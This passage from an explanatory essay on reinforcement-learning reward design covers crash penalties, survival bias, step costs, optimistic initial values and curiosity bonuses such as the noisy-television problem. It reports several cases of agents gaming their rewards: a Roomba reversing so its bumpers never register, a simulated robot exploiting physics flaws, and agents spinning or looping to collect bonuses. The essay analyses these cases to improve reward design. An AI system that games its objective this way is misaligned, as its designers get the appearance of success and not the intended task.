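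The policies that froze were not the best ones available. The researchers' own method first searches for complete movements that press the button, then uses them as a starting point for learning. Under the same raised penalty, all its policies solved the task, with returns well above Domino's. Pressing the button was therefore still worth more than staying away, which Domino had failed to learn.

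On the same task, with the ordinary penalty, Braun and colleagues also tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters. The noise made the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended not to touch anything. The penalty was the same, but the arm's attempts were more likely to go wrong, which is enough to make standing still the better choice.

### Ending the episode instead of charging for the crash

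An alternative is to drop the crash penalty, so that an agent that crashes loses only its future rewards. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2025), in *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at this design while training a small wheeled robot on a simulated racetrack. Their earlier designs rewarded throttle and penalised collisions and positions near the walls. The robot then stayed too far from the walls, which slowed its laps.

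The reward that worked best in simulation was the square of the throttle, from 0 to 1, with the episode ending when the robot touched a wall. A robot at full throttle earns 1 per step, so with the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, its future rewards are worth up to 100. A crash forfeits all of that. At half throttle the loss is at most 25. The effective crash penalty grows with the robot's performance, so the designer doesn't have to set it. Early in training, the robot earns little and so has little to lose by crashing, which means the penalty doesn't deter it from exploring. Standing still earns nothing, so the robot has no incentive to freeze either. The design depends on positive rewards, because if every step had a negative net reward, the robot would benefit from ending the episode by crashing.

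Under the new reward, the robot learned to swing its steering rapidly from one side to the other, which exploited flaws in the simulator's physics. On the real robot, the policy drove a zigzag path and failed. The researchers multiplied the throttle reward by five and gave a reward of −2 whenever the steering command jumped from one extreme to the other between two steps. With these changes, the policy worked on the real robot without further training.

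In a simulated field of trees and boulders, the racetrack policy covered 88% of the area. Two agents trained in that field, with a shaped reward designed for exploration, covered 52% and 8%. The simpler reward can't be credited with the whole difference, because the training environment also changed.

An agent can also avoid a penalty by avoiding the sensor that triggers it. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduces a list that includes a well-known anecdote about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back to register a collision. This is the owner's story, not a documented experiment, but the mechanism is plausible.

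### Paying an agent to move

If freezing is the problem, a designer may be tempted to reward movement directly. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so for a simulated car that has to work its way out of narrow dead ends by driving forwards and backwards. The car receives 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. On every step it also receives:

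|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

where v is its speed, ω is its rate of turn and θ is the angle between its heading and the goal. According to Xiong and colleagues, the first two terms discourage freezing and the third encourages the car to head for the exit. They present this as the reason for the terms, not as a measured effect.

They also say that a collision loses far more reward than these extra terms can add. This is true for a single step, but the extra terms add up over an episode. The car's speed is at most 1 and its rate of turn at most 3.58, so the first two terms can add up to 4.58 per step. A car that rocked back and forth with its wheels fully turned, without hitting anything, could collect about 2,290 in an episode of 500 steps. The third term would roughly cancel out. Even with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the total reward from the start would be about 455 for rocking,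 compared with about 385 for driving straight to the goal in 50 steps.

Xiong and colleagues moved on to tighter dead ends only after the car had reached the goal in 60% of training episodes, so the loophole did not stop it from learning to escape. A car also gets out of a dead end by rocking back and forth, which may have hidden the problem or even helped. In an open space, the same reward could easily produce a car that drives in circles.

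### Survival bias

The sign of the reward alone can determine whether an agent prefers long or short episodes. The clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations rather than from a task reward written by the designer. In a common method, generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability, D, that the expert made a given move. The agent gets more reward for moves with a higher D.

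Two formulas for this reward are common: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that they encourage different behaviour, because an agent receives nothing once the episode is over. A reward that is positive on every step therefore favours long episodes, as the constant added in the corridor does. This effect is called survival bias. A reward that is negative on every step favours ending the episode in whatever way is quickest.

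The example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the first move and 2/3 for the second. With the positive formula and logarithms to base 10, the rewards are 0.30 and 0.48. Moving back from state 2 to state 1 earns about 0, because the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert returns 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before finishing returns about 1.06, so the agent earns more by delaying than by copying the expert.

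Kostrikov and colleagues then removed the imitation by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every move earned the same positive reward. They trained an agent this way on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad position. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Part of a method's success on such a task can therefore come from the sign of its reward. But on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

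Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how high the discount factor γ must be for an agent to earn more by looping than by finishing. Suppose the agent earns R for each expert move and 0 for any other. At the last step before the goal, it can finish and earn R once, or alternate between wrong and right moves forever. Alternating is worth γR / (1 − γ²), which exceeds R whenever γ is above 0.618, and most designers use far higher values.

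They tested the effect in five small grid tasks. In two of them, the episode can end early only if the agent succeeds. In the other three, it can also end early if the agent fails. The table gives the success rates over 60 test runs per task.

| Task | How it can end in failure | Constant positive reward | Constant negative reward | Learned negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | Only by time limit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
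| Find a key and unlock a door | Only by time limit | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Cross a room with lava | Touching the lava | 0% | 65% | 85% |
| Open the red door out of four | Opening another door | 0% | 38% | 93% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | Opening the blue door first | 0% | 0% | 83% |

A constant reward contains no information about the task, but a constant negative reward was enough for the agent to solve the empty room, where reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. In the task with four doors, the same reward made the agent go to the nearest door, which is correct about a quarter of the time. Even with a positive reward learned from demonstrations, agents almost never succeeded in any of the tasks, and their episodes ran to the time limit.

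The two groups proposed different remedies. Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so ending it no longer earns zero by default. This resembles the corridor robot that kept receiving its extra 0.2 after leaving. Jena and colleagues object that the method may not distinguish a good ending from a bad one. In their tests, an agent trained with it opened the correct door only 26% of the time, although they used their own version of the algorithm, which may have affected the score.

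Their alternative is the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. It had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all five tasks, with 97% for both the four doors and the lava. However, Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that agents commonly learn to end the episode early under this reward. Early in training the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative. An agent at that stage is in much the same position as the one that lost 0.1 per step and could end the episode by losing 1.

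## What happens when exploring is not rewarded?

In Sutton and Barto's exercise, the maze robot never gets better at escaping. One cause is that rewards aren't discounted, so a slow escape scores as well as a fast one. If the robot keeps trying every move, its estimates of the moves' values all converge on 1, the score for escaping. This includes walking into a wall, because the robot can still escape afterwards. If the robot breaks ties at random, it then goes back to wandering.

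The other possible cause is that the robot has hardly ever found the exit. Until it first finds the exit, every reward is 0 and every estimate stays at 0, with or without discounting, so the robot has no basis for choosing one move over another.

### How long a random search takes

Suppose a corridor has n cells, with the exit just beyond the last one. Moving right takes the robot one cell forward. Moving left sends it back to the first cell, or into the wall if it is already there. A robot that moves at random gets out only when it moves right n times in a row.

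Let E(n) be the average number of moves this takes. The robot first has to move right n − 1 times in a row. Its next move gets it out half the time, and otherwise it has to start again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2

The average number of moves needed to reach the exit is 2, 6, 14 and 30 for one to four cells, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 for n cells. Each extra cell roughly doubles the average. With 20 cells it is about 2.1 million moves, and if each episode stops after 1,000 moves, only about 1 episode in 2,100 reaches the exit.

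This explosion depends on left moves sending the robot far back. If a left move takes it back by only one cell, the average is n(n + 1), or 420 moves for 20 cells. Koenig (1997) shows in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that in any maze where the robot can undo each move with one other move, the average number of moves for random search grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. An ordinary grid is therefore a poor test of how well an agent explores, since even random moves do reasonably well there.

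Search time also grows exponentially with the distance to the goal when random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it. Whitehead (1991) gives the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. If 55% of the moves that change the robot's distance from the goal take it further away, adding ten steps to the starting distance multiplies the search time by about seven.

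Like a left move in the corridor, a crash that ends the episode sends the agent back to the start. Replacing harmless bumps with crashes can therefore turn an easy search into a very hard one, regardless of the size of the penalty.

### What a cost per move changes

Whitehead proved that Q-learning searches at random until its first success if its estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a small change to the reward is enough to fix this without an extra exploration mechanism. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every move and nothing at the goal, where the episode ends.

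An earlier paper, Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), sets out the algorithm. All estimates start at 0. The agent always takes the move with the highest estimate and breaks ties in any way it likes. It then replaces that estimate with:

−1 + γ × (best estimate in the next state)

This is the Q-learning rule with a step size of 1. An untried move has an estimate of 0 and a tried one has an estimate of −1 or less, so the agent prefers moves it hasn't tried.

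The proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many states, and the agent can reach the goal from all of them;
- each move always has the same result;
- the agent can tell which state it is in and whether it has reached the goal.

Under these assumptions, the agent reaches the goal within a number of moves proportional to e × d, where e is the number of state-move pairs and d is the distance to the goal from the farthest state. If no two moves in a state lead to the same place, e is at most n² for n states, and d is at most n − 1, so the bound is at most proportional to n³. In a grid with four moves per cell, e is 4n, so the bound is at most proportional to n². This bound applies to the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and learning the shortest route can take longer.

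### Four cells by hand

In the corridor with four cells, A to D, moving left sends the robot back to A. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. When its two estimates are equal, the robot always picks left, which is always the wrong choice.

The robot starts in A, goes left and hits the wall. Its estimate for left in A falls to −1 + 0 = −1. The estimate for right in A is still 0, so the robot goes right to B, and that estimate also falls to −1. In B both estimates are 0, so the robot goes left, back to A, where the best estimate is now −1. The estimate for left in B therefore falls to −1 − 1 = −2.

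The whole run takes 16 moves: bump, B, A, bump, B, C, A, B, C, D, A, bump, B, C, D, exit. The robot makes the wrong move only once in each of B, C and D. When it gets out, its estimates are:

| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 |
| B | −2 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

The eight estimates add up to −16, or −1 for each move, and the reason for this also explains why the search can't go on for long. With its sign reversed, each estimate is a guess at how many moves the robot needs to get out. The sum of all eight guesses, minus the best guess for the robot's current cell, rises by 1 with each move, except for some of the bumps. At the exit there is nothing to subtract, so the sum of the guesses equals the number of moves.

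But no guess can exceed the true distance. In a corridor of n cells, the true distances add up to 3n(n + 1)/2, and at most n + 1 bumps go uncounted. The robot therefore gets out within 3n(n + 1)/2 + n + 1 moves, however it breaks ties.

| Cells | Random moves, average | With a cost per move, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 35 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 176 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 651 |
| 50 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3,876 |

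Koenig found a similar gap in a simulated task of stacking 50 blocks, where taking a block off the stack knocked the whole stack down. Random moves would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps on average, while the method with a penalty for each move took 6,838. When a wrong move removed only one block, the averages were about 5,000 steps for random moves and 640 for the method with the penalty.

### What the robot learns from one bump

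The next table compares four reward schemes in the same corridor. In each, the robot bumps into the wall in A, goes right to B, and then goes left back to A. The discount factor is 0.9, except in the scheme with a penalty per move, which has no discounting.

| Scheme | Left in A after the bump | Right in A, untried | Left in B after the return | Right in B, untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the exit only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
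| +1 at the exit, bump penalty of 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 1 per move | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| +1 at the exit, estimates start at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

When only the exit is rewarded, the robot learns nothing from bumping into the wall or losing its progress. If bumps are penalized, it learns to avoid the wall in A but learns nothing from being sent back from B, which wastes far more time. It still moves at random everywhere except A. The average search falls from 30 moves to about 23, or from 2.1 million to about 1.6 million with 20 cells. That is about a quarter shorter, but each extra cell still doubles the search.

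A penalty for each move makes the robot rank both mistakes below the moves it hasn't tried. The penalty doesn't immediately teach the robot that walls are useless, because its estimate for moving right in A also falls to −1. As a result, the robot bumps into walls three times before it gets out.

The size of the penalty makes no difference to this search. With a penalty of 0.001 per move, all the estimates are a thousand times smaller, but their order is the same, so the robot makes the same 16 moves.

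The sign of the added reward does matter. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, walking out is still the best policy after 0.01 is added to every reward. But if a greedy robot starts with all its estimates at zero and bumps first, its estimate for bumping rises to 0.01 while the untried move stays at 0, so it keeps bumping forever. It would have to move at random sometimes to discover anything better.

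An agent can search slowly even if it prefers moves it has tried less often. In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon built an electronic mouse that explored a maze by taking each available move in turn. Koenig analysed the general rule of always picking the move made least often, and found that it can take exponential time in corridors like this one. A count records only how often the robot has tried a move, while a Q-learning estimate also includes the cost of getting to the exit from wherever the move leads. When the robot is sent back from D, its estimate for that move drops to −3, whereas a count would go up by only 1.

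### Where the guarantee stops

The bound is a worst case, and no algorithm that starts without a map can guarantee one that grows more slowly than n³. Koenig and Simmons describe an environment in which any such algorithm can need at least (n³ − n)/6 moves. They also show that building a map can help a great deal in some environments. In one, Q-learning can need a number of moves proportional to n³, while a version that builds a map needs at most a number proportional to n².

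The proof does not cover environments where moves have random results, such as Russell and Norvig's grid, where the agent sometimes slips. Koenig explains that a few unlucky results can push the estimate for a good move below its true value. A greedy agent then avoids the move and never corrects the error. Other algorithms have polynomial guarantees for these environments. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of results in this area, includes one such guarantee by Kearns and Singh from 1998.

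Even a polynomial bound can be too large to be useful, because n is the number of states, not cells. If a maze has 20 doors that can each be open or closed, it has about a million times as many states as cells. A robot that sees through a camera may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it can't try every move in every state.

### Optimistic starting values

A cost per move helps because it makes every true value negative, so a starting estimate of 0 for an untried move is optimistic. A designer can get the same effect by starting with higher estimates instead of changing the reward.

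If the exit gives +1 and γ is below 1, no move can be worth more than 1. Koenig proved that a robot whose estimates all start at 1 makes exactly the same moves, until it first reaches the goal, as the robot that pays 1 per move. Each bump or wasted move multiplies an estimate by γ where the other robot would subtract 1, and the order of the estimates is the same. (Some other shaping rewards are also equivalent to a choice of starting values.)

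Changing the starting values leaves the best policy as it was, because their effect fades as the agent learns. The penalty per move stays in the reward and can change the best policy by making a crash worthwhile, as in the last section's examples. A designer who only wants the agent to search better therefore has a reason to change the starting values first.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates. A new network's outputs are usually close to zero. Subtracting a constant b from every reward lowers all the true values by b / (1 − γ), so the outputs start too high by that amount. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, they start 10 too high, and the agent favors moves it hasn't tried. Adding a constant makes the outputs start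 too low, so the agent is cautious, which is useful when it has to learn from a fixed set of past data and can't test its guesses.

In a grid with +1 in the far corner and no other reward, subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning find the goal much faster. This also worked better than rewarding the agent for visiting places it had rarely been. The researchers point out that an agent has to reach a new place before it can collect a bonus for it, whereas an optimistic estimate of the place's value attracts the agent before its first visit.

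They also state that the constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but their proof assumes that episodes never end early. If episodes can end early, the constant acts as a penalty for each step.

### Why optimism fades in a neural network

When an agent keeps its estimates in a table, lowering the estimate for one move doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training it on moves the agent has made also changes its estimates for moves the agent has never tried. If the first thousand moves all turn out worse than predicted, the network may learn to give lower estimates for every move. Untried moves then no longer look better than tried ones, so the estimates no longer lead the agent to explore.

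*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) objects that starting a network with high outputs is not enough, because nothing keeps them high for new states and moves. Its algorithm keeps the optimism outside the network by counting how often the agent has made each move and adding a bonus to the network's estimate when the count is low. It uses the raised estimates both to choose moves and to train the network. In tasks that were hard to explore, agents using this algorithm did better than similar agents that were rewarded for novelty but had no optimistic estimates.

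Sun and Han's experiments show that a shifted reward can still help a network explore, so the optimism doesn't always disappear immediately. But Koenig and Simmons's guarantee no longer holds, and how much optimism remains depends on how the network generalises.

Experiments with real robots suggest that a penalty on every step often helps by teaching the agent to reach the goal quickly once it has found it, whereas in Koenig and Simmons's proof the penalty itself leads the agent to the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports nearly 200 hours of training on several kinds of robot, which learned from camera images with a constant negative reward on every step. The robots learned reliably from scratch, and their final policies could be better than those trained with more detailed guidance. However, this worked only if the untrained policy already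 reached the goal often enough, largely by chance.

The paper also recommends tuning the time limit rather than treating it as a fixed part of the task. With a short limit, a robot that has wandered off starts over sooner, but if the limit is too short, the robot never reaches the goal.

### An agent that spun in place

When exploring is risky as well as unrewarded, an agent may learn to avoid it altogether. Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020), in *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*, trained a simulated robot to find objects in furnished homes, using only a camera. The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right. An episode ended when it reached the object, hit something or ran out of time. Its reward at each step was:

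r = success + δ × (new place − collision) + 0.01d

Success, new place and collision are each 1 if the event happens on that step and 0 otherwise. A place counts as new if it is far enough from everywhere the robot has been in that episode. The distance travelled in the step, d, was 0.2, and the researchers set δ to 0.25. Reaching the object therefore added 1 to the reward, a new place added 0.25, a collision subtracted 0.25 and an ordinary step forward added 0.002.

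Without the reward for new places, the robot learned to spin on the spot to avoid collisions, and it had trouble breaking the habit. This is plausible given the numbers, but the researchers mention it in one sentence and give no measurements, so it is unclear how often it happened.

Spinning earns 0, like standing still in the last section's examples. If every failed attempt ends in a crash, setting out is better than spinning only when the robot succeeds more than 20% of the time. An untrained robot in an unfamiliar home will succeed far less often. The reward for moving is too small to help, because one collision cancels the reward from 125 steps forward.

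The reward for reaching one new place offsets the penalty for a collision, and two new places put the robot ahead even if it then crashes without finding anything. Exploring can therefore earn more than spinning long before the robot is good at finding objects, and the practice eventually makes it good at finding them. Looking for the object was probably the optimal policy even without the bonus, so the bonus mainly helped the robot learn it.

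A step cost would also have made spinning score below 0, but it might have taught the robot to crash early. Another option is to let the robot survive collisions. In many simulators, it then learns to drive into a wall at an angle and slide along it, which gets it around the edge of a simulated building but would not work in a real one. Morad and colleagues took an agent that had won a 2019 navigation contest and retrained it under their stricter rule, which penalized each collision and ended the episode immediately. The agent failed to learn an effective policy in the one home where they tested this.

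Besides the exploration bonus, the choice of training tasks also helped their own robot. They matched the tasks to its ability, with many easy ones at first, so that it succeeded often enough to learn. With the rest of the training kept the same, this worked clearly better than choosing tasks at random. Where a designer can start the agent close to the goal, doing so may provide much of the benefit of an exploration bonus.

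### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto distinguish the score a designer uses to judge an agent from the reward the agent learns from. Designers usually treat the two as one, but the best reward is whichever leads a particular agent to the highest score, and it can differ from the score itself. The paper uses this distinction to defend rewards such as exploration bonuses, which seem to break Sutton and Barto's rule that a reward should specify only what the agent should achieve.

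Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop the argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). If an agent could plan perfectly with everything it knows, no reward would work better than the score itself. Real agents have limited time, memory and foresight, and a different reward can make up for some of these limits.

For example, suppose a robot has a correct map of the 20-cell corridor but can plan only two moves ahead. If only the exit gives a reward, every plan it considers has zero reward until it is two moves from the exit, so it moves at random through the first 18 cells, which takes more than 500,000 moves on average. If it also gets a bonus of 0.1 for each cell it enters for the first time in an episode, its plans always favor going right, and it gets out in 20 moves. The bonus therefore helps even though the designer cares only about how soon the robot leaves.

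A robot that could plan 20 moves ahead would get out just as fast without the bonus, and in a different maze the bonus could slow it down. With γ = 0.9, a robot standing next to the exit earns more discounted reward by first visiting an unexplored dead end, a two-move detour, if the bonus is above 0.19. The right bonus therefore depends on both the agent and the task, so a designer who improves the agent's planning has to check the reward again.

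## What goes wrong when exploring is rewarded?

An exploration bonus goes wrong when the agent can keep collecting it without getting better at the task. Whether the agent can do this depends on what the bonus measures and whether it fades as the agent gains experience.

### Three formulas

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state s:

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 0.1, the first visit earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01.

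An agent with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, computed from a model that gives every image a probability. If seeing an image once more raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.011, an increase of one tenth, the pseudo-count is 1/0.1 = 10, as if the agent had already seen the image about ten times.

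Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. A neural network f predicts the next observation from the current state and action, and the agent earns the squared error:

bonus = β × ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

The function φ turns the next image, s′, into a shorter list of numbers called features, and the double bars denote the distance between the prediction and the actual features. Researchers usually call this bonus "curiosity".

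Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a third bonus, which uses two networks. The target network, h, has random weights that never change. The predictor, g, learns to copy the target's output on the images the agent meets:

bonus = β × ‖g(s) − h(s)‖²

The predictor's error is small for images like those the agent has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The target's output has no meaning in itself, but it is useful because it depends only on the image, so randomness does not add to the predictor's error.

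### Why it matters whether the bonus fades

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a fixed bonus above 0.19 for entering B makes shuttling between A and B better than leaving. With a fixed bonus of 2, shuttling is worth about 10.5 and walking out is worth 2.81, no matter how long the robot trains. If the bonus is instead 2/√N, where N is the number of times the robot has entered B, it drops below 0.19 by the 111th entry, and walking out is better from then on.

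The same reasoning works for any task:

1. Suppose that after long training, no state has a bonus above ε.
2. The bonuses then add between 0 and ε/(1 − γ) to the return of any policy.
3. A policy can therefore overtake the best policy for the task only if its task return is within ε/(1 − γ) of the best.
4. As ε shrinks, so does this margin. Once it is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, adding the bonus no longer changes which policy is best.

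With γ = 0.99 and no bonus above 0.001, the agent can lose at most 0.1 of task return. A count-based bonus that starts at 0.1 needs 10,000 visits to a state to fall to 0.001, which may take a long time. The argument also depends on the agent's value estimates keeping up with the falling bonus.

If the agent can always earn some minimum bonus e per step, step 4 fails. The e/(1 − γ) term never shrinks, so the bonus becomes a permanent part of the task.

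Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, compared the two cases in a choice among 100 levers, where one lever gives a reward of 10 and the others give nothing. One bonus depended on how many different levers the agent had tried, a number that cannot exceed 100. This bonus belongs to a family that preserves the best final policy, which the next section explains. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and still settled on the right one. The other bonus was ten times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the last ten pulls. With this bonus, the agent kept switching between the right lever and the others. Switching was correct under the reward as written, because cycling through ten levers that include the right one earns an average of 1 + 10 ln 10 (using natural logarithms), or about 24 per step, compared with 10 for always pulling the right lever.

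Some exploration bonuses reset every episode, so they never fade over training. The bonus for new places that stopped Morad's robot from spinning is one example. If such a bonus is large enough to make a detour to a dead end worthwhile, the robot will make that detour in every episode, even after thousands of visits.

Designers have a reason to use an exploration bonus that restarts each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared this kind of bonus with ones that carry over between episodes. In Habitat, a realistic simulator of many different homes, the restarting bonus did well and the bonuses that carried over did poorly. The study's results favour a bonus that carries over when every episode has the same layout. Combining the two kinds was a reasonable compromise, but in Habitat it still did worse than the restarting bonus alone.

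A bonus can also fade too soon. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the bonus from random network distillation disappears over time because the predictor adapts too well, which leaves the agent without guidance. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the predictor's target so that one can calculate how the bonus converges. The paper's analysis treats different states as independent, although a neural network tends to give similar states similar outputs.

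### Curiosity without a task reward

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tested a curiosity bonus that used features from a network trained to guess the agent's action from the images before and after it. Features that help with this guess describe things the agent can affect and tend to leave out irrelevant movement, such as leaves in the wind.

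One test used VizDoom, a 3D game, with nine rooms joined by corridors and a reward of +1 for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, an agent with a curiosity bonus reached it every time, while an agent without the bonus never learned to reach it. At 350 steps, the agent with the bonus succeeded in two of three runs, and the other agent succeeded in none.

The researchers then removed the task reward. The curious agent still learned to walk along corridors and between rooms "instead of bumping into walls or getting stuck in corners", while an agent that moved at random often got stuck against a wall. Pathak and colleagues support this with maps and videos rather than a count of bumps. The bonus formula may explain the result. After a bump the view hardly changes, so the next image is easy to predict and the bonus is close to zero. Curiosity can therefore discourage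 bumps without a bump penalty, because the agent misses the bonus it could have earned by moving. If hitting walls had unpredictable results, the same bonus would encourage the agent to hit them.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained with only a curiosity bonus got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It could not get past a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. When the researchers moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there with only the curiosity bonus, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it earned almost no bonus. With no task reward either, its policy slowly got worse.

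In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents with no task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. They hid the end of each episode from the agents because of the survival bias described earlier. In Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The curious agents scored higher than agents that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak's features, and in 70% with features from an untrained random network.

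Scoring higher than random play is a weak test, and the curious agents failed it in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The researchers suggest that curiosity works in many games because designers arrange them so that progress leads to new things. Death sends the player back to a familiar start. Few warehouses or offices are arranged this way, so the results may depend more on how games are designed than on curiosity itself.

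### The noisy television

A prediction error shrinks with experience only if there is something to learn. Suppose a television next to the robot shows a new random image at every step. The network can never learn to predict the next image, so the robot earns a steady bonus e for watching. Like the mistaken bonus for hitting a wall, this bonus is worth e / (1 − γ) if the robot collects it forever.

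Now suppose an exit worth +1 is 50 moves away, and the route there is so familiar that it earns no bonus. Leaving is worth γ⁴⁹, so watching is better when e is above γ⁴⁹(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Value of leaving | Bonus per step above which watching is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0057 | 0.0006 |
| 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.0074 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.0061 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.0010 |

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 makes watching the television worth 1.00 and leaving worth 0.61. Tuning the discount factor does not help much, because a low γ makes the distant exit nearly worthless and a high γ makes the endless bonus more valuable. The robot tolerates the largest bonus and still leaves when γ = 0.98, but even then a bonus of less than one hundredth of the exit's reward can keep it at the television. If the exit is twice as far away, about half that bonus is enough.

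Pathak and colleagues tested their features against noise by filling 40% of the agent's view with random dots. Their agent still found the vest every time, while one that predicted raw pixels struggled. But the dots changed regardless of what the agent did, so the features could leave them out.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built a harder test, a nine-room maze with a reward of +1 at the far end. An agent without a curiosity bonus never reached the reward, while an agent with one usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Because the noise now depended on the agent's own action, features meant to capture what the agent can affect no longer filtered it out. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

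Randomness in the game itself can have the same effect as a television. The random network distillation experiments also tested an agent with a next-observation bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the network could not predict whether the next image would show the same room or the other. This agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152.

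### Separating noise from ignorance

Random network distillation removes the prediction error caused by randomness in what happens next. Unfamiliar images still produce error, so the agent can still keep watching a television that shows a stream of new ones.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) subtracts expected noise from the exploration reward. The network predicts both the next observation and how much it will vary, and the agent receives reward only for prediction error beyond that expected variation. A noisy television should then give no reward, but only after the network has learned how noisy it is.

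Another approach is to reward learning progress. If the error on a prediction falls from 8 to 4 and then to 2, the agent earns 4 and then 2. If the error stays at 8, as it would in front of a television, the agent earns nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses a version that compares the logarithm of the current error with an estimate of its value before the latest update. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, this bonus faded after about 150 steps for both predictable and random images. The bonus that subtracts expected noise took about 400 steps to fade, and until then it was larger for the random images.

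Another remedy is to reward the agent only for views that take many steps to reach from any view in its memory. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) used this against a problem similar to the television problem, in which agents keep firing a weapon because each shot changes the picture. The view after a shot is only one step from the view before it, so it earns no reward.

Hou and colleagues compared several bonuses in a simulated car task. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each agent explored, averaged over five runs.

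| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from memory | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

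All the bonuses did worse with noise. Learning progress did best in the noisy version, but several other bonuses led to more exploration when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement bonus in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the results for learning progress varied widely between runs. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration that resists noise as an open problem.

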